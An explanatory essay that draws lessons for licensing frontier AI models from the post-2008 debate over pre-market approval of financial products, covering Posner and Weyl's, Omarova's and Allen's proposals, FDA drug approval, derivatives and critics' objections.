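# Approval before release for frontier AI models: lessons from the debate over licensing financial products

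## What it means to require approval before a product is sold

Under pre-market approval, a firm may not sell or release a product until a public authority has authorized that product. Few American agencies hold this power. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has it over medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration over new types of aircraft, and the Environmental Protection Agency over pesticides. Most other goods go on sale without permission, and the authorities step in if something goes wrong.

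After the 2008 financial crisis, several scholars wanted to extend the rule to finance. *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Posner and Weyl, 2013), for example, proposed an agency to screen new financial products as the FDA screens drugs. People are now having a similar debate about the most capable AI models, and it became much less theoretical in June 2026, when the US government forced two released models offline.

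### Approval and its alternatives

A product licence allows one product to be sold, while a firm licence allows a company to do business in a field. The United States mostly uses firm licences for trading in futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date). With limited exceptions, people and companies that handle these trades must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, as the CFTC's *Futures Market Basics* explains. The CFTC then knows who is in the business and can revoke the registration of a firm that misbehaves, but it has not necessarily reviewed what the firm will sell next.

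Disclosure is a lighter rule than approval. A company that offers securities to the American public must publish a description of its business and of the security, along with accounts that independent accountants have certified. The Securities and Exchange Commission may check that the papers meet the requirements, but it "does not evaluate the merits of offerings" and leaves that to investors. Telling investors more does little to protect other people whom a product may harm. Hilary Allen, a law professor, pointed out in *The Possibilities and Practicalities of Financial Product Preapproval* (2015), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that a complex contract can harm outsiders even when both parties to it are sophisticated, because each such contract adds a link along which a shock can travel.

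Under self-certification, a firm declares that its product meets the rules and may sell it unless the regulator objects in time. The regulator often has very little time to object. An exchange that wants to list a new contract need only file by the close of business on the working day before trading starts, according to the CFTC's *Self-Certification Filing Procedures*. The filing contains the contract's terms, a statement that it complies with the law, and a concise explanation of why it complies. The exchange may also ask for formal approval, but it must self-certify the contract as well if it wants to begin trading before the CFTC answers. In June 2026 the CFTC began accepting one set of documents for several closely related contracts, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Streamlines Product Self-Certification Process* (2026).

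Product intervention is a regulator's power to restrict or ban a product already on sale. European authorities have had it since January 2018. According to *Product Intervention*, published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), ESMA must first find a serious concern for investors, markets or financial stability that neither existing rules nor national regulators have dealt with. Its measures lapse after three months unless it renews them, but national regulators can impose permanent ones. In 2018 ESMA used the power to stop firms selling binary options to ordinary investors. These options pay a fixed sum if a price meets some condition and nothing otherwise.

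The last form is liability, where no authority acts beforehand and people who suffer harm sue. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) named four factors that determine whether suing afterwards or regulating in advance is preferable: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. In his formal model, published in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither method reduces risk properly alone, because the regulator knows too little and a firm that may escape a suit or go bankrupt takes too little care. Using both is generally better.

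| Rule | If the regulator does nothing | Who must prove what | When the evidence comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-market approval | The product stays off the market | The firm, that the product meets the standard | Before sale |
| Firm licence | New firms stay out; licensed firms keep selling | The firm, that it is fit to do business | Before the firm starts trading |
| Disclosure | The sale goes ahead | A misled buyer, that the disclosure was false or incomplete | Facts about the firm before sale, performance after |
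| Self-certification | The product goes on sale | The firm asserts compliance; the regulator must find the fault | A short filing before sale, the rest after |
| Product intervention | The product stays on sale | The regulator, that the concern is serious | After sale |
| Liability | The product stays on sale | The injured person, in court | After the harm |

What happens when a regulator does nothing probably matters most, since regulators are busy and there are many products. Slate's *Default Rules and Regulatory Agency Design* uses aviation to compare two presumptions, forbidden until approved and allowed until restricted. Requiring approval first has made airliners the safest way to travel, but it has also slowed innovation, kept the number of new manufacturers low and placed a heavy burden on people who fly for fun.

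American drug law shifted in two steps from allowing drugs to be sold by default to requiring approval first. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts how a company in 1937 sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. If the agency missed the deadline, the drug could go on sale, so the law was closer to self-certification than to approval. Congress did not require the FDA's explicit approval, or proof that a drug works as well as proof that it is safe, until 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

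### False approval and false refusal

An approval authority can wrongly approve a product that does net harm, or wrongly refuse or delay one that would do net good. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call these Type I and Type II errors and give a drug example of each. The first is the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial in which it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to it. The second is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. One critic estimated that the delay in a single such drug caused over 10,000 deaths a year. Both estimates are uncertain, because the Vioxx memorandum was controversial and the beta-blocker estimate rested on no rigorous statistical method. Carpenter and Ting knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted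 the latter.

Officials have reason to fear approving a harmful product more than refusing a good one. Henry Miller, who spent about fifteen years at the FDA, wrote in *Drug Kingpin* (2010), in Issues in Science and Technology, that approving a harmful product can end a career, while keeping a good one from patients usually goes unnoticed. Patients who die for lack of an unapproved drug rarely know that it exists. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay hostile to the agency, adds that mistaken approvals tend to be corrected because injuries lead to complaints and withdrawal, while nothing comparable exposes mistaken refusals. It repeats Miller's story from the early 1980s, when his team was ready to recommend approving a new form of insulin after four months. The average review then took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but would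 not sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

These accounts come from critics, and a single anecdote is weak evidence. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose history of the FDA Miller reviewed unfavourably, described the same motive in the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), saying that the agency is slow because it wants to avoid visible mistakes. He also found that arthritis drugs were approved faster than asthma drugs, which he attributed to arthritis patients being older, richer and more politically active. AIDS patients also put pressure on the FDA for withholding drugs. The bias toward refusal therefore seems to depend on how much pressure patients can put on the agency.

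Counting a regulator's decisions is not enough to measure how often it approves bad products or keeps good ones off the market. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and at each stage it can run another costly experiment, submit the product, or give up. If the regulator approves a product of quality *x*, the firm gains *x* and the regulator gains *x − k*, where *k* stands for the regulator's extra caution. Firms anticipate the regulator's decision, so they do not submit the worst products. The regulator still cannot reliably separate products that just meet its standard from those that fall just short. An approval rule therefore also affects products that firms abandon before submitting them, some of which may have been good.

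### How the FDA approves a drug

Both debates model approval on American drug regulation. A company first tests a compound on animals and asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Phase 1 trials look for side effects and safe doses in 20 to 100 people; phase 2 trials look for early signs of benefit in up to several hundred; phase 3 trials, with 300 to 3,000 patients, last one to four years and supply most of the safety evidence. According to rough figures in the FDA's *Step 3*, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so six or seven in every hundred that enter human trials pass all three. The company then submits all its data. The FDA aims to act on at least 90% of applications within ten months for standard drugs and six for priority ones, so the trials account for most of the wait. The FDA can also require further studies after a drug goes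 on sale. For decades the agency generally wanted two rigorous trials, but in the five years to early 2026 it approved about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs on the basis of one, and in February 2026 its leaders announced that one would become the default (AP, 2026).

### Derivatives and the 2008 crisis

Most of the financial products in dispute are derivatives, which are contracts whose payout depends on the price of something else or on an event. The CFTC's *Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work* gives the example of a Kansas farmer who expects to harvest 50,000 bushels of wheat and can make a reasonable profit at $3.50 a bushel. In spring, the farmer sells ten futures contracts of 5,000 bushels each at that price. By harvest, wheat has fallen to $3.00. The farmer buys the contracts back at that price, gains 50 cents a bushel, or $25,000, and sells the wheat for $150,000 if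 the local price is the same. The total is $175,000, which is $3.50 a bushel. If wheat had risen to $4.00, the farmer would have lost $25,000 on the contracts and made it back on the crop.

That is hedging, which means using a contract to reduce a risk one already bears. Suppose someone with no wheat sells the same ten contracts. This person stands to gain or lose $25,000 on the same price movements, with no crop to offset the result, and needs a deposit of only $6,500. That is speculation, which means taking on a new risk in the hope of profit. Because the contract is identical in both cases, an agency that wanted to approve hedging products and refuse speculative ones could not tell them apart by reading the terms and would have to guess who was going to buy.

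The derivatives at the centre of the 2008 crisis were credit default swaps. The seller of a swap promises to pay if a borrower or a security defaults, and the buyer pays a regular fee. This resembles insurance, except that the buyer need not own the thing insured. Many swaps covered products built from home loans. Banks had pooled mortgages into securities, then pooled those securities again into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), on the theory that good loans in one region would offset losses in another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found that when house prices fell, borrowers defaulted across the country together and the models behind CDOs failed. The insurer AIG had sold swaps on CDOs without enough money to pay out on them all, and the government rescued it in September 2008. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts AIG's losses on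 those swaps at more than $30 billion, and reports that it lost at least $21 billion more in a separate operation that had put insurance company assets into mortgage securities.

Insurance Journal (2011), drawing on the findings of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reported that deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from overseeing AIG's swaps, although the swaps resembled insurance, and that AIG had set up the unit in London and chosen a weak American supervisor. This suggests a gap in the law, but the Commission also concluded that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. The Federal Reserve, for example, could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending. A new power to refuse products is therefore of little use if the agency that holds it does not want to refuse any.

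### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so today's frontier models will later be ordinary. Developers train a model by running a long computation over large amounts of data, which produces a huge set of numbers called weights or parameters. The weights determine how the model behaves, and they amount to a single computer file, so anyone with a copy of that file effectively has the model.

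Deployment means making a model available to users outside the developer. Usually the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can run or alter the model and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A rule that applies only at the point of sale misses internal use, and it does not stop a thief from copying the weights beforehand. *Certified Safe* would therefore require permission before training as well as before deployment.

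Before release, developers and outside testers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. But the model does not stay the same after testing. The developer can update it. Customers can often train it further on their own examples, a process called fine-tuning, and researchers have shown that customers can use this to remove safeguards even when the developer keeps the weights private. Other companies build software around a model that gives it new tools and tasks; *Certified Safe* mentions one such product for military planning and another for software engineering. Users also find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Allen thought the threshold problem in approving financial products was deciding when an altered product becomes a new one. The same problem arises with AI models, perhaps more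 often, because a small change to the weights or the surrounding software may greatly change what the model can do.

Both debates center on the same four questions. The first is whether anyone can foresee the harm a product might cause. This depends on predictive validity, meaning how well a judgement or test made before sale forecasts what the product does afterwards, and forecasting is hard when the harm depends on who uses the product and for what. The second is what is lost through delay, and who loses it. The third is who decides, and what stops them from using that power for some other purpose. The fourth is whether the authority can enforce its rule when a bank can write much the same contract in another country and anyone with a downloaded model can run it without the authority knowing.

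## The case for approving financial products before sale

Scholars called for safety checks on consumer credit before they called for them on derivatives. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, pointed out that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, yet a lender could sell a family a mortgage with the same chance of making them lose their home. In 2008 she and Oren Bar-Gill proposed a commission to oversee the safety of consumer loans, as an existing agency does for household goods. *License to Deal* (Omarova, 2012) reports that Daniel Carpenter then suggested letting the commission block new loan products. A lender would file a marketing plan and a schedule for collecting trial data, and the commission would have 180 days to object. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 but did not explicitly give it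 the power to approve products before sale.

Justifying approval for derivatives required a different argument, because most buyers were banks, funds and companies with expert staff. Epstein and Crotty (2009) based one early proposal for an agency like the FDA on a "financial precautionary principle". Posner and Weyl, the law professor Saule Omarova, and Hilary Allen made the fullest cases. All would require a firm to justify its product before selling it, but they disagree about what the agency should try to prevent.

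### Why a bet can leave both sides worse off

When a shop sells a television, both sides gain, because the buyer values the television more than the money and the shop values the money more. Posner and Weyl, a law professor and an economist then at the University of Chicago, argue that many financial trades appear to benefit both sides in this way but don't. Suppose one investor thinks a share is worth $100, another thinks it is worth $110, and they trade at $105. At most one of them is right, and whatever one gains the other loses, so together they gain nothing and each has taken a risk. The trade does help if the seller is selling only because they need cash.

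Posner and Weyl give three reasons why people who dislike risk would make such trades. They may enjoy gambling, but a casino provides that more cheaply. At least one party may be confused. Or they may be engaged in regulatory arbitrage, arranging a deal to profit from differences between rules. A bank's creditors, for example, have little reason to watch it closely if the government will repay them when it fails. The bank can therefore use derivatives to take on more risk, keep the profits if its bets succeed and leave the public with much of the loss if they fail. Posner and Weyl think confusion and arbitrage are extremely common.

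The bets also use up money and talent. In a companion paper, *A Proposal for Limiting Speculation on Derivatives*, Weyl and Posner (2012) argue that disclosure rules miss the main problem, which is that firms spend heavily on inventing products for gambling and arbitrage. One of their examples of waste is a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that saved traders three milliseconds. Farmers deciding what to plant don't need prices that quickly. *Against Casino Finance*, in National Affairs, adds that finance grew to more than 8% of American GDP in the 2000s, well above its share in the boom of the 1920s. That growth is weaker evidence of waste than the cable, since an industry can also grow because people want what it sells.

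### The same contract for hedgers and gamblers

A constructed example shows how one contract can do good or harm. A farmer will end the year with wealth of 120 if the summer is wet and 80 if it is dry. A hotel owner will have 80 if it is wet and 120 if it is dry. Each kind of summer has a 50% chance. Both people have logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which losing 20 hurts more than gaining 20 helps. The certainty equivalent of a risky prospect is the sure amount that a person would value equally. For the farmer and the hotel owner it is:

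exp(½ ln 120 + ½ ln 80) = √(120 × 80) = 97.98

They now sign a contract under which the farmer pays the hotel owner 20 after a wet summer and the hotel owner pays the farmer 20 after a dry one. Each ends up with 100 whatever the weather, so each one's certainty-equivalent wealth rises from 97.98 to 100.

Two gamblers, each with a certain 100, sign the same contract. One puts the chance of a wet summer at 60% and the other at 40%, and each takes the side he thinks is more likely to win. Each estimates that the contract has raised his certainty-equivalent wealth to 102.03. But the true chance is 50%, so each has taken on exactly the risk that the farmer and the hotel owner got rid of, and his certainty-equivalent wealth has fallen to 97.98.

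The pair loses even if one gambler is right about the odds. If the true chance of a wet summer is 60%, the gambler who thought so has certainty-equivalent wealth of 102.03 and the other has 94.09. Their combined expected utility is the same as it was at 50%, because whatever the weather, one gambler ends up with 120 and the other with 80, instead of 100 each.

Measured in utility, each hedger gains ln 100 − ½(ln 120 + ln 80), or 0.0204, and each gambler loses the same amount. If a share *h* of the users are hedgers, the average effect per user is:

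0.0204*h* − 0.0204(1 − *h*)

This is zero when *h* is one half. If hedgers are the majority, the product does more good than harm. Posner and Weyl use the same threshold in the published article, where the agency asks whether people will probably use a product "more often for insurance than for gambling".

The threshold is one half only because gamblers in the example bet the same amount as hedgers hedge, but the amounts can differ. At even odds, a person with log utility who believes the chance of winning is 60% will stake 20, while one who believes it is 70% will stake 40. Staking 40 lowers each gambler's utility by 0.0872, more than four times the loss from staking 20, so hedgers would have to make up 81% of users for the product to break even. The hedgers in the example also have no other protection. If they could already narrow their range to between 90 and 110, the new contract would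 add only 0.0050 to each hedger's utility, and the break-even share would be 80% even if gamblers staked only 20.

The calculation also assumes that everyone values money in the same way, that hedgers can find each other without needing gamblers to take the other side, and that the contracts neither harm nor inform anyone else. The most contestable assumption is that one should judge both gamblers by a single set of odds, because each gambler gained when judged by his own beliefs. Someone who thinks adults should be free to act on their beliefs, even when the two sides cannot both be right, will probably reject the argument at this step. Posner and Weyl reply that people who want to gamble can do it in a casino, where they are more likely to understand the risk and get some entertainment for their money.

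### An old rule against betting on other people's lives

In eighteenth-century England, people bought life insurance on politicians and other celebrities and collected the money when those celebrities died. The Life Assurance Act of 1774 stopped this by requiring buyers to have an insurable interest, meaning that they must stand to lose something if the insured event happens. A woman has an insurable interest in the life of the husband who supports her, but not in the life of a prime minister she has never met.

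The usual defence of requiring an insurable interest is that someone who buys insurance on a stranger's life has a reason to murder him. Posner and Weyl find this weak, because the insurer would have to pay the claim and can refuse suspicious business. They think a better defence is that, like the gamblers' contract, insurance without an insurable interest adds risk instead of reducing it.

The doctrine still governs ordinary insurance in the United States, but it never covered most derivatives. State insurance agencies regulated only policies sold by insurance companies, and New York's agency declined to regulate credit default swaps in 2000. American courts also had a rule against enforcing wagers, but they struggled to apply it because they asked whether the parties "intended" to gamble or had a "legitimate interest", when they needed to know what else each party owned.

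Both rules take effect after the sale, when somebody asks a court to enforce a contract. Posner and Weyl want an agency to apply the same principle before the sale. They present this partly as a return to older practice, since until 2000 a federal regulator had to approve new futures contracts and asked what economic purpose each one served.

### How the agency would estimate who will use a product

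Posner and Weyl's proposed regulator, the Financial Products Agency, would start from the demand estimate that a firm already makes when deciding whether to launch a product. The agency would count the people who lose money when the event that triggers a payout happens, and find out what protection they can already buy. It would then estimate how much they would pay for better protection, which gives the product's value for hedging.

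Speculative demand is harder to estimate, and Posner and Weyl sort it by motive. Some banks would buy a new instrument to hold less capital against the same risk. Banks already report their capital, so the agency could work out how much the instrument would let them reduce it. It could estimate demand for tax avoidance in a similar way. Other buyers follow rules of thumb, such as pension funds that favour anything rated AAA, and the agency could get some idea of how much they would buy from sales of earlier highly rated products.

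Simple disagreement is the hardest motive to predict, because it depends on what catches people's imagination. Posner and Weyl suggest studying which features of past products attracted speculators and asking professional forecasters what the new product is worth. If the forecasters all agree, people have little to bet about, but a wide spread of answers is a warning that the product may attract speculation.

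Posner and Weyl's best worked example concerns securities that would pay out according to the growth of different countries' economies. The economist Robert Shiller had proposed them as insurance against a slump at home, and he and Stefano Athanasoulis calculated that Americans could gain about $400 each. Another economist, Alp Simsek, then took betting into account, using the spread of forecasts in a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey to estimate how much investors would disagree. He found that speculation would cost thousands of dollars per person, and that this would still outweigh the benefit of insurance if the public disagreed a tenth as much as the forecasters. Posner and Weyl call this analysis "extremely primitive", and it assumes that people would bet as much as their beliefs justify, which few people do. But it shows that an agency could use public data to estimate whether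 a product's harm from speculation would exceed its benefit as insurance.

If the comparison of hedging and speculation gave no clear answer, the agency would look at other effects. A product might make it cheaper for companies to raise money, give their managers better incentives, or reveal useful information, as betting markets on elections perhaps do. It might also speed up trading beyond the point where the prices could help anyone make a real decision. The firm would have to prove any benefit, and Posner and Weyl set a high standard for claims about better prices, since they knew of no research clearly linking more accurate prices to better investment.

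These other effects may matter more than Posner and Weyl intended. By Simsek's calculation, the national income securities fail the main test badly. Yet Posner and Weyl call them a close case because the securities might help governments raise money and plan. If an agency can set aside such a lopsided result, its decisions will depend on judgement much more than one would expect from a numerical test.

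The agency could approve a product, refuse it, or approve it for some buyers only. It might, for example, let a firm sell only to people with an insurable interest, and courts would refuse to enforce the firm's contracts with anyone else. The agency could also approve a product provisionally when it could not predict how people would use it. Posner and Weyl imagine it provisionally approving life insurance, then demanding sales records from the insurers and banning the product if speculative contracts outnumbered hedging ones. They admit that counting contracts is crude and would prefer to compare the utility gained and lost, though this is harder. In the example of the farmer and the gamblers, if the gamblers bet twice as much as the hedgers, a product with 60% hedgers would pass the count but still do net harm.

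Posner and Weyl expected most reviews to consist of calculations on existing data. No trials would take place, so they expected the process to be much cheaper and quicker than drug approval, and more like a merger review.

### Their verdicts on past products

In a February 2012 working paper, Posner and Weyl asked what the agency would have done if firms had brought it well-known products for the first time.

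| Product | Likely verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Life insurance | Approve for buyers with an insurable interest | It protects families, but others could use it to bet on deaths |
| Index mutual funds | Favourable | They spread risk across many small investors and offer speculators little |
| Commodity futures | Approve | Prices guide planting, storage and consumption |
| House price derivatives | Approve | Owners and lenders have few other ways to hedge local prices |
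| National income securities | Close case | Speculation probably outweighs insurance, but there may be wider benefits |
| Credit default swaps, buyer owns the bond | Allow | Buyers cannot speculate with them, though they have little use |
| Credit default swaps, buyer does not own the bond | Refuse | They make it cheap to bet on default |
| Currency and interest rate swaps | Refuse | Users could hedge by selling one asset and buying another |
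| Share options | Refuse | Few people face the risk that options insure against |
| Derivatives on volatility and correlation, including CDOs | Refuse | They helped banks obtain high ratings without reducing risk |

The list is severe, since it includes interest rate swaps, which companies commonly use to hedge. The case for refusing swaps depends on whether selling one asset and buying another is as easy as using a swap. As the constructed example showed, the value of the alternative can change the threshold considerably.

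Posner and Weyl would exempt every product already on sale, so none of these refusals would have taken a product off the market. They say that reviewing all existing products would be too much work, and that new ones are usually more dangerous because people disagree more about their value and regulators have not yet closed the loopholes. Their example is share options, which companies once used to pay executives more than shareholders realised and banks used to avoid capital rules. By 2012 much of this had become harder, and options had also become a source of information for the Federal Reserve. Posner and Weyl would have refused options when they were new, but by then saw little reason to ban them.

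Posner and Weyl could check only one of their verdicts against what happened, the one on house price derivatives, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange listed in 2006. Traders took only $612 million in positions over the next year and a half, and then the market shrank. Posner and Weyl concede that an agency would have overestimated both the benefits and the harms, although they think approval would still have been right. Because hardly anyone bought these derivatives, the case is weak evidence about whether an agency could have spotted a dangerous product.

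Posner and Weyl also think finance resembles medicine in ways that justify unusual controls. Few people can judge a complicated investment, just as few can judge a drug. Mistakes also take a long time to show, especially in finance. Most medicines produce some results within a year or two, while a financial product can look sound until a once-in-a-lifetime crisis. This delay is a good reason not to rely on buyers to learn from experience, but the agency would have the same difficulty learning whether its approvals had been sound. Posner and Weyl worry less that the agency would refuse a good product, because they think people can already hedge fairly well and would lose little if a new product came late or never came.

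### Omarova's case against needless complexity

Omarova's argument starts with derivatives dealers, mostly large banks, which design the contracts and take the other side of them. A dealer earns the most from a product while it is new, because competitors can soon copy it and bring the price down. This gives dealers a reason to keep introducing new products, whether or not customers need them. Omarova calls the result strategic complexity. Buyers cannot easily value the products, and firms lose track of their own exposure. When prices start to fall, investors who never understood what they owned all try to sell at once.

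Omarova accepts that some complex products help companies hedge. But a firm that creates a new one does not pay for the risk it adds to everyone else. She thought the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, did not address this problem. It required standardised derivatives to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, but exempted tailor-made contracts, even though these were probably the most complex and risky.

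Omarova would give a new Financial Product Approval Commission the power to approve products, and a complex product would have to pass all of its tests.

Under the economic purpose test, the firm must say who will use the product and show that it meets a business need that existing products do not. It must also show that this need significantly outweighs any use for speculation or regulatory arbitrage. If the only likely users are banks, insurers, hedge funds and similar firms, the commission would presume against approval. The firm could overcome this presumption by showing, for example, that the product hedges a risk that a bank takes on by lending to productive businesses.

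The institutional capacity test requires the seller to be able to manage the product's risks and monitor its market. The commission could therefore refuse one firm a product that it might allow another to sell. This works somewhat like a licence for the firm, but one that applies to a single product.

The systemic effects test is whether the product would make the financial system unacceptably more fragile or raise other serious public policy concerns. It is the broadest test and probably the hardest to apply, because a product's danger depends on how much of it firms sell and what else they hold.

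Omarova puts the burden of proof on the firm throughout, because the firm knows the most about the product and has the strongest motive to withhold what it knows. *From Reaction to Prevention* (Omarova 2013), a shorter version of the proposal, also targets leverage, the use of borrowed money or its equivalent to enlarge a bet.

### What she takes from drugs, chemicals and futures

Omarova looked for precedents in American drug approval, the CFTC's approval of futures contracts between 1974 and 2000, and the European Union's rules on chemicals. The chemicals rules bear directly on whether to exempt old products. Before 2006, European companies had to test new chemicals produced in quantities as small as ten kilograms a year, while more than 100,000 substances already on the market in 1981 were exempt. This gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested substances, and only about 3,000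 new ones reached the market in the 25 years after 1981.

The EU replaced this system with REACH, a regulation that covers both old and new chemicals. A company that makes or imports more than one ton of a substance a year must register it and supply data, and the requirements grow with the quantity. Only the most dangerous substances need permission for each use. The experience counts against Posner and Weyl's exemption for old products, because a bank that cannot get a new derivative approved may sell more of an old one. It also shows that a regulator can cover old products without reviewing every product in full.

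Omarova also sets out the limits of these precedents. Drug and chemical companies can test their products, but nobody can test a derivative in a market sealed off so that no harm can spread. The futures rules did not rely on such tests, but they covered a small number of exchanges, whose interests were closer to the public's than those of a dealer selling its own contracts. None of the three systems aimed mainly to prevent a financial crisis. She called her proposal an "intellectual experiment", which seems right, because it rests more on an account of what went wrong than on evidence that approval would have stopped it.

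Omarova also argued that drug approval has survived decades of industry complaints because it protects life and health. The futures rules were meant to curb excessive speculation, and exchanges got rid of them by arguing that they made American markets less competitive. She therefore wanted Congress to state in the law that preventing systemic risk comes before firms' profits, unless there is a compelling policy reason to decide otherwise.

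### Allen's case for precaution

Allen (2015), in *Putting the 'Financial Stability' in Financial Stability Oversight Council*, reaches a similar rule through more openly precautionary reasoning. She argues that the financial system exists to support growth in the wider economy, so regulators should care more about keeping it stable than about making it efficient. An efficient market in a new derivative is worth little if it helps cause the failure of the banks that lend to everyone else.

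Her main worry is how complex products connect to one another. She explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that when one product is built on another, the terms of the underlying product become difficult to change. A bank that still owns a mortgage can agree to lower payments when the borrower gets into trouble. Once firms have built several layers of securities on that mortgage, any change to it affects every layer, so its terms are harder to adjust when doing so might stop a crisis from spreading.

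Regulators usually have less money and expertise than the firms they oversee. Allen (2015), in *The Road to Precautionary Review of Financial Products*, argues that regulators who answer complicated products with complicated rules enter an arms race they are bound to lose. Allen (2013), in *A New Philosophy for Financial Stability Regulation*, had proposed making the industry show why a new product does not need regulation. She thought this would ease the shortage of funding and expertise and make it harder for the industry to capture its regulator. The first benefit is more plausible than the second, because firms would have to produce the analysis, though officials would still need enough skill to find its flaws. The second is more doubtful because a firm that needs officials' approval has more reason to try to win them over.

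To address the problem of scope, Allen proposed a catalogue of financial products modelled on the classification of living things. She tried it on a CDO made out of other CDOs. Its kingdom would be "financial product", its phylum would be "security", and the lower levels would record its underlying assets and how many times they had been repackaged. A regulator could then see how much a new product differed from similar ones. The categories must not be so narrow that every transaction counts as a new product. Allen expected the first version to be expensive, but thought it would help regulators watch for growing risks even if no approval rule followed. The catalogue does not settle how large a difference should trigger a review, and firms would have a strong incentive to design products that fell just below the threshold.

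She was not optimistic about the politics, because the United States tends to resist precautionary rules when the cost falls on a powerful, well-organised industry and the harm is uncertain, even if it could be catastrophic. She thought Europe was more promising, and that the United States might be more open to the idea after another crisis. In *Driverless Finance*, Allen (2019) later extended the precautionary argument to the sophisticated algorithms that financial firms use.

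### Three views of the harm

The proposals would treat some products differently. Suppose the two gamblers hand their stakes to a neutral party before the summer starts. Posner and Weyl would still object to the contract, because both gamblers have taken on risk without any benefit in return. Allen would have much less reason to object, since the money is there to pay the winner and nobody else can lose by it. Omarova's commission would probably refuse the product for lack of an economic purpose, although she is more concerned about what speculation does to the financial system.

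Suppose that every buyer of a product is a hedger, but they all buy it from one firm, which could not pay if they all claimed at once. The product easily passes Posner and Weyl's main test. It should fail Omarova's test of institutional capacity, and Allen would see how one failure could spread to every buyer. AIG had this weakness. Its ability to pay did not depend on whether its customers owned the securities they had insured, so requiring an insurable interest would have reduced the number of swaps it could sell without making the remaining swaps any safer. Posner and Weyl say they mostly leave systemic risk aside and expect it to fall as speculation does.

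Omarova also doubts that hedging and speculation are as separate as Posner and Weyl's proposal requires. A bank may buy a derivative to hedge a position that was itself a bet, and a long series of hedges can end in a very large bet. An agency that counted each of these trades as insurance would approve too much. But Omarova's own economic purpose test also weighs business need against speculation, and she chose not to define speculation in the law. Her commission would have to make much the same distinction as Posner and Weyl's agency, with less guidance.

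The proposals would also need different evidence. Posner and Weyl's agency could estimate losses to users from surveys, bank reports and the record of similar products, and could revise a provisional approval once it had sales figures. The harm that worries Omarova and Allen may not appear in that data until a crisis, and it could be far larger than the losses of the people who bought the product. Omarova and Allen therefore presume against approval instead of relying on an estimate. Under their rules, a useful product could be rejected just because its seller cannot prove that it would be safe in a crisis.

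## The case against: can a regulator judge a financial product in advance?

In April 2012 the New York Times columnist Gretchen Morgenson recommended Posner and Weyl's proposal, which economists and lawyers soon attacked. Most wrote short blog posts, so they relied more on arguments and examples than on data. Their main claim was that officials cannot tell what a financial product will do before people trade it. The history of credit ratings and of state controls on share offerings allows a rough test of that claim.

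### Judging a product that nobody has used

John Cochrane, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought the comparison with drugs failed immediately. The FDA can use a randomised trial to find out whether patients get better. A financial agency would have to separate hedging from speculation, and economists still cannot agree how to do that for shares and options after 400 years of trading. Posner and Weyl suggested using statistics on past products to predict which new ones would attract speculators. Cochrane replied that nobody had credibly done this for even one existing security. He also doubted that the spread of experts' valuations would reveal much. He suggested giving 100 analysts all of a company's data except its share price and seeing how many came within a factor of ten of that price. If few did, ordinary shares would look like a gambling product by this test.

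The Center for Economic Research and Forecasting at California Lutheran University agreed that assessing new products is a good idea in principle, but pointed out that the agency would have to rely on thought experiments.

People also find new uses for products. Cochrane says that traders invented share options purely for speculation. A trader whose spies had seen a heavily laden ship coming up the Thames could bet on East India Company stock and risk only the few pounds the option cost. Traders began hedging with options much later. Junk bonds, which are bonds from companies with poor credit, later gained a riskier use. Posner and Weyl praise them for helping small firms raise money, but in the 1980s savings and loan associations used them to take risks much like those of shares, because the rules allowed the associations to buy only bonds.

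Pielke (2012), in *Why Regulation of Financial Innovation Cannot Follow an FDA Model*, endorsed an argument from The Economist that financial products mostly become dangerous when they change and spread. The Economist also argued that many bad products fail before then, and that products can only be tested in the market. Pielke therefore wanted regulators to monitor products in use, though he conceded that regulators do this poorly except after crashes.

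Cochrane thought he had an "airtight logical proof" that the agency could not stop regulatory arbitrage. Bank supervisors and tax officials often need ten years or more to work out how a product gets around their rules. If anyone could work it out in advance, they would already have stopped it. This is a good argument but not a proof, because a supervisor may understand a trick but have no legal power to stop it, or may not hear of the product until it is widespread. An approval rule would at least make the firm describe the product and explain who would want it.

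Posner and Weyl's best reply is that their proposal requires less foresight than their critics suppose. The agency would estimate demand over the short to medium term, as a firm does before a launch, and could approve a doubtful product provisionally. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* (2015), they later answered a similar criticism by saying that their opponent exaggerated how hard it is to value the effects of financial rules. But Cochrane doubts that firms usually make such demand estimates. In his account, a company asks Goldman Sachs for a new kind of swap, other companies want one too, and an exchange eventually lists a standard version, all without a planned launch.

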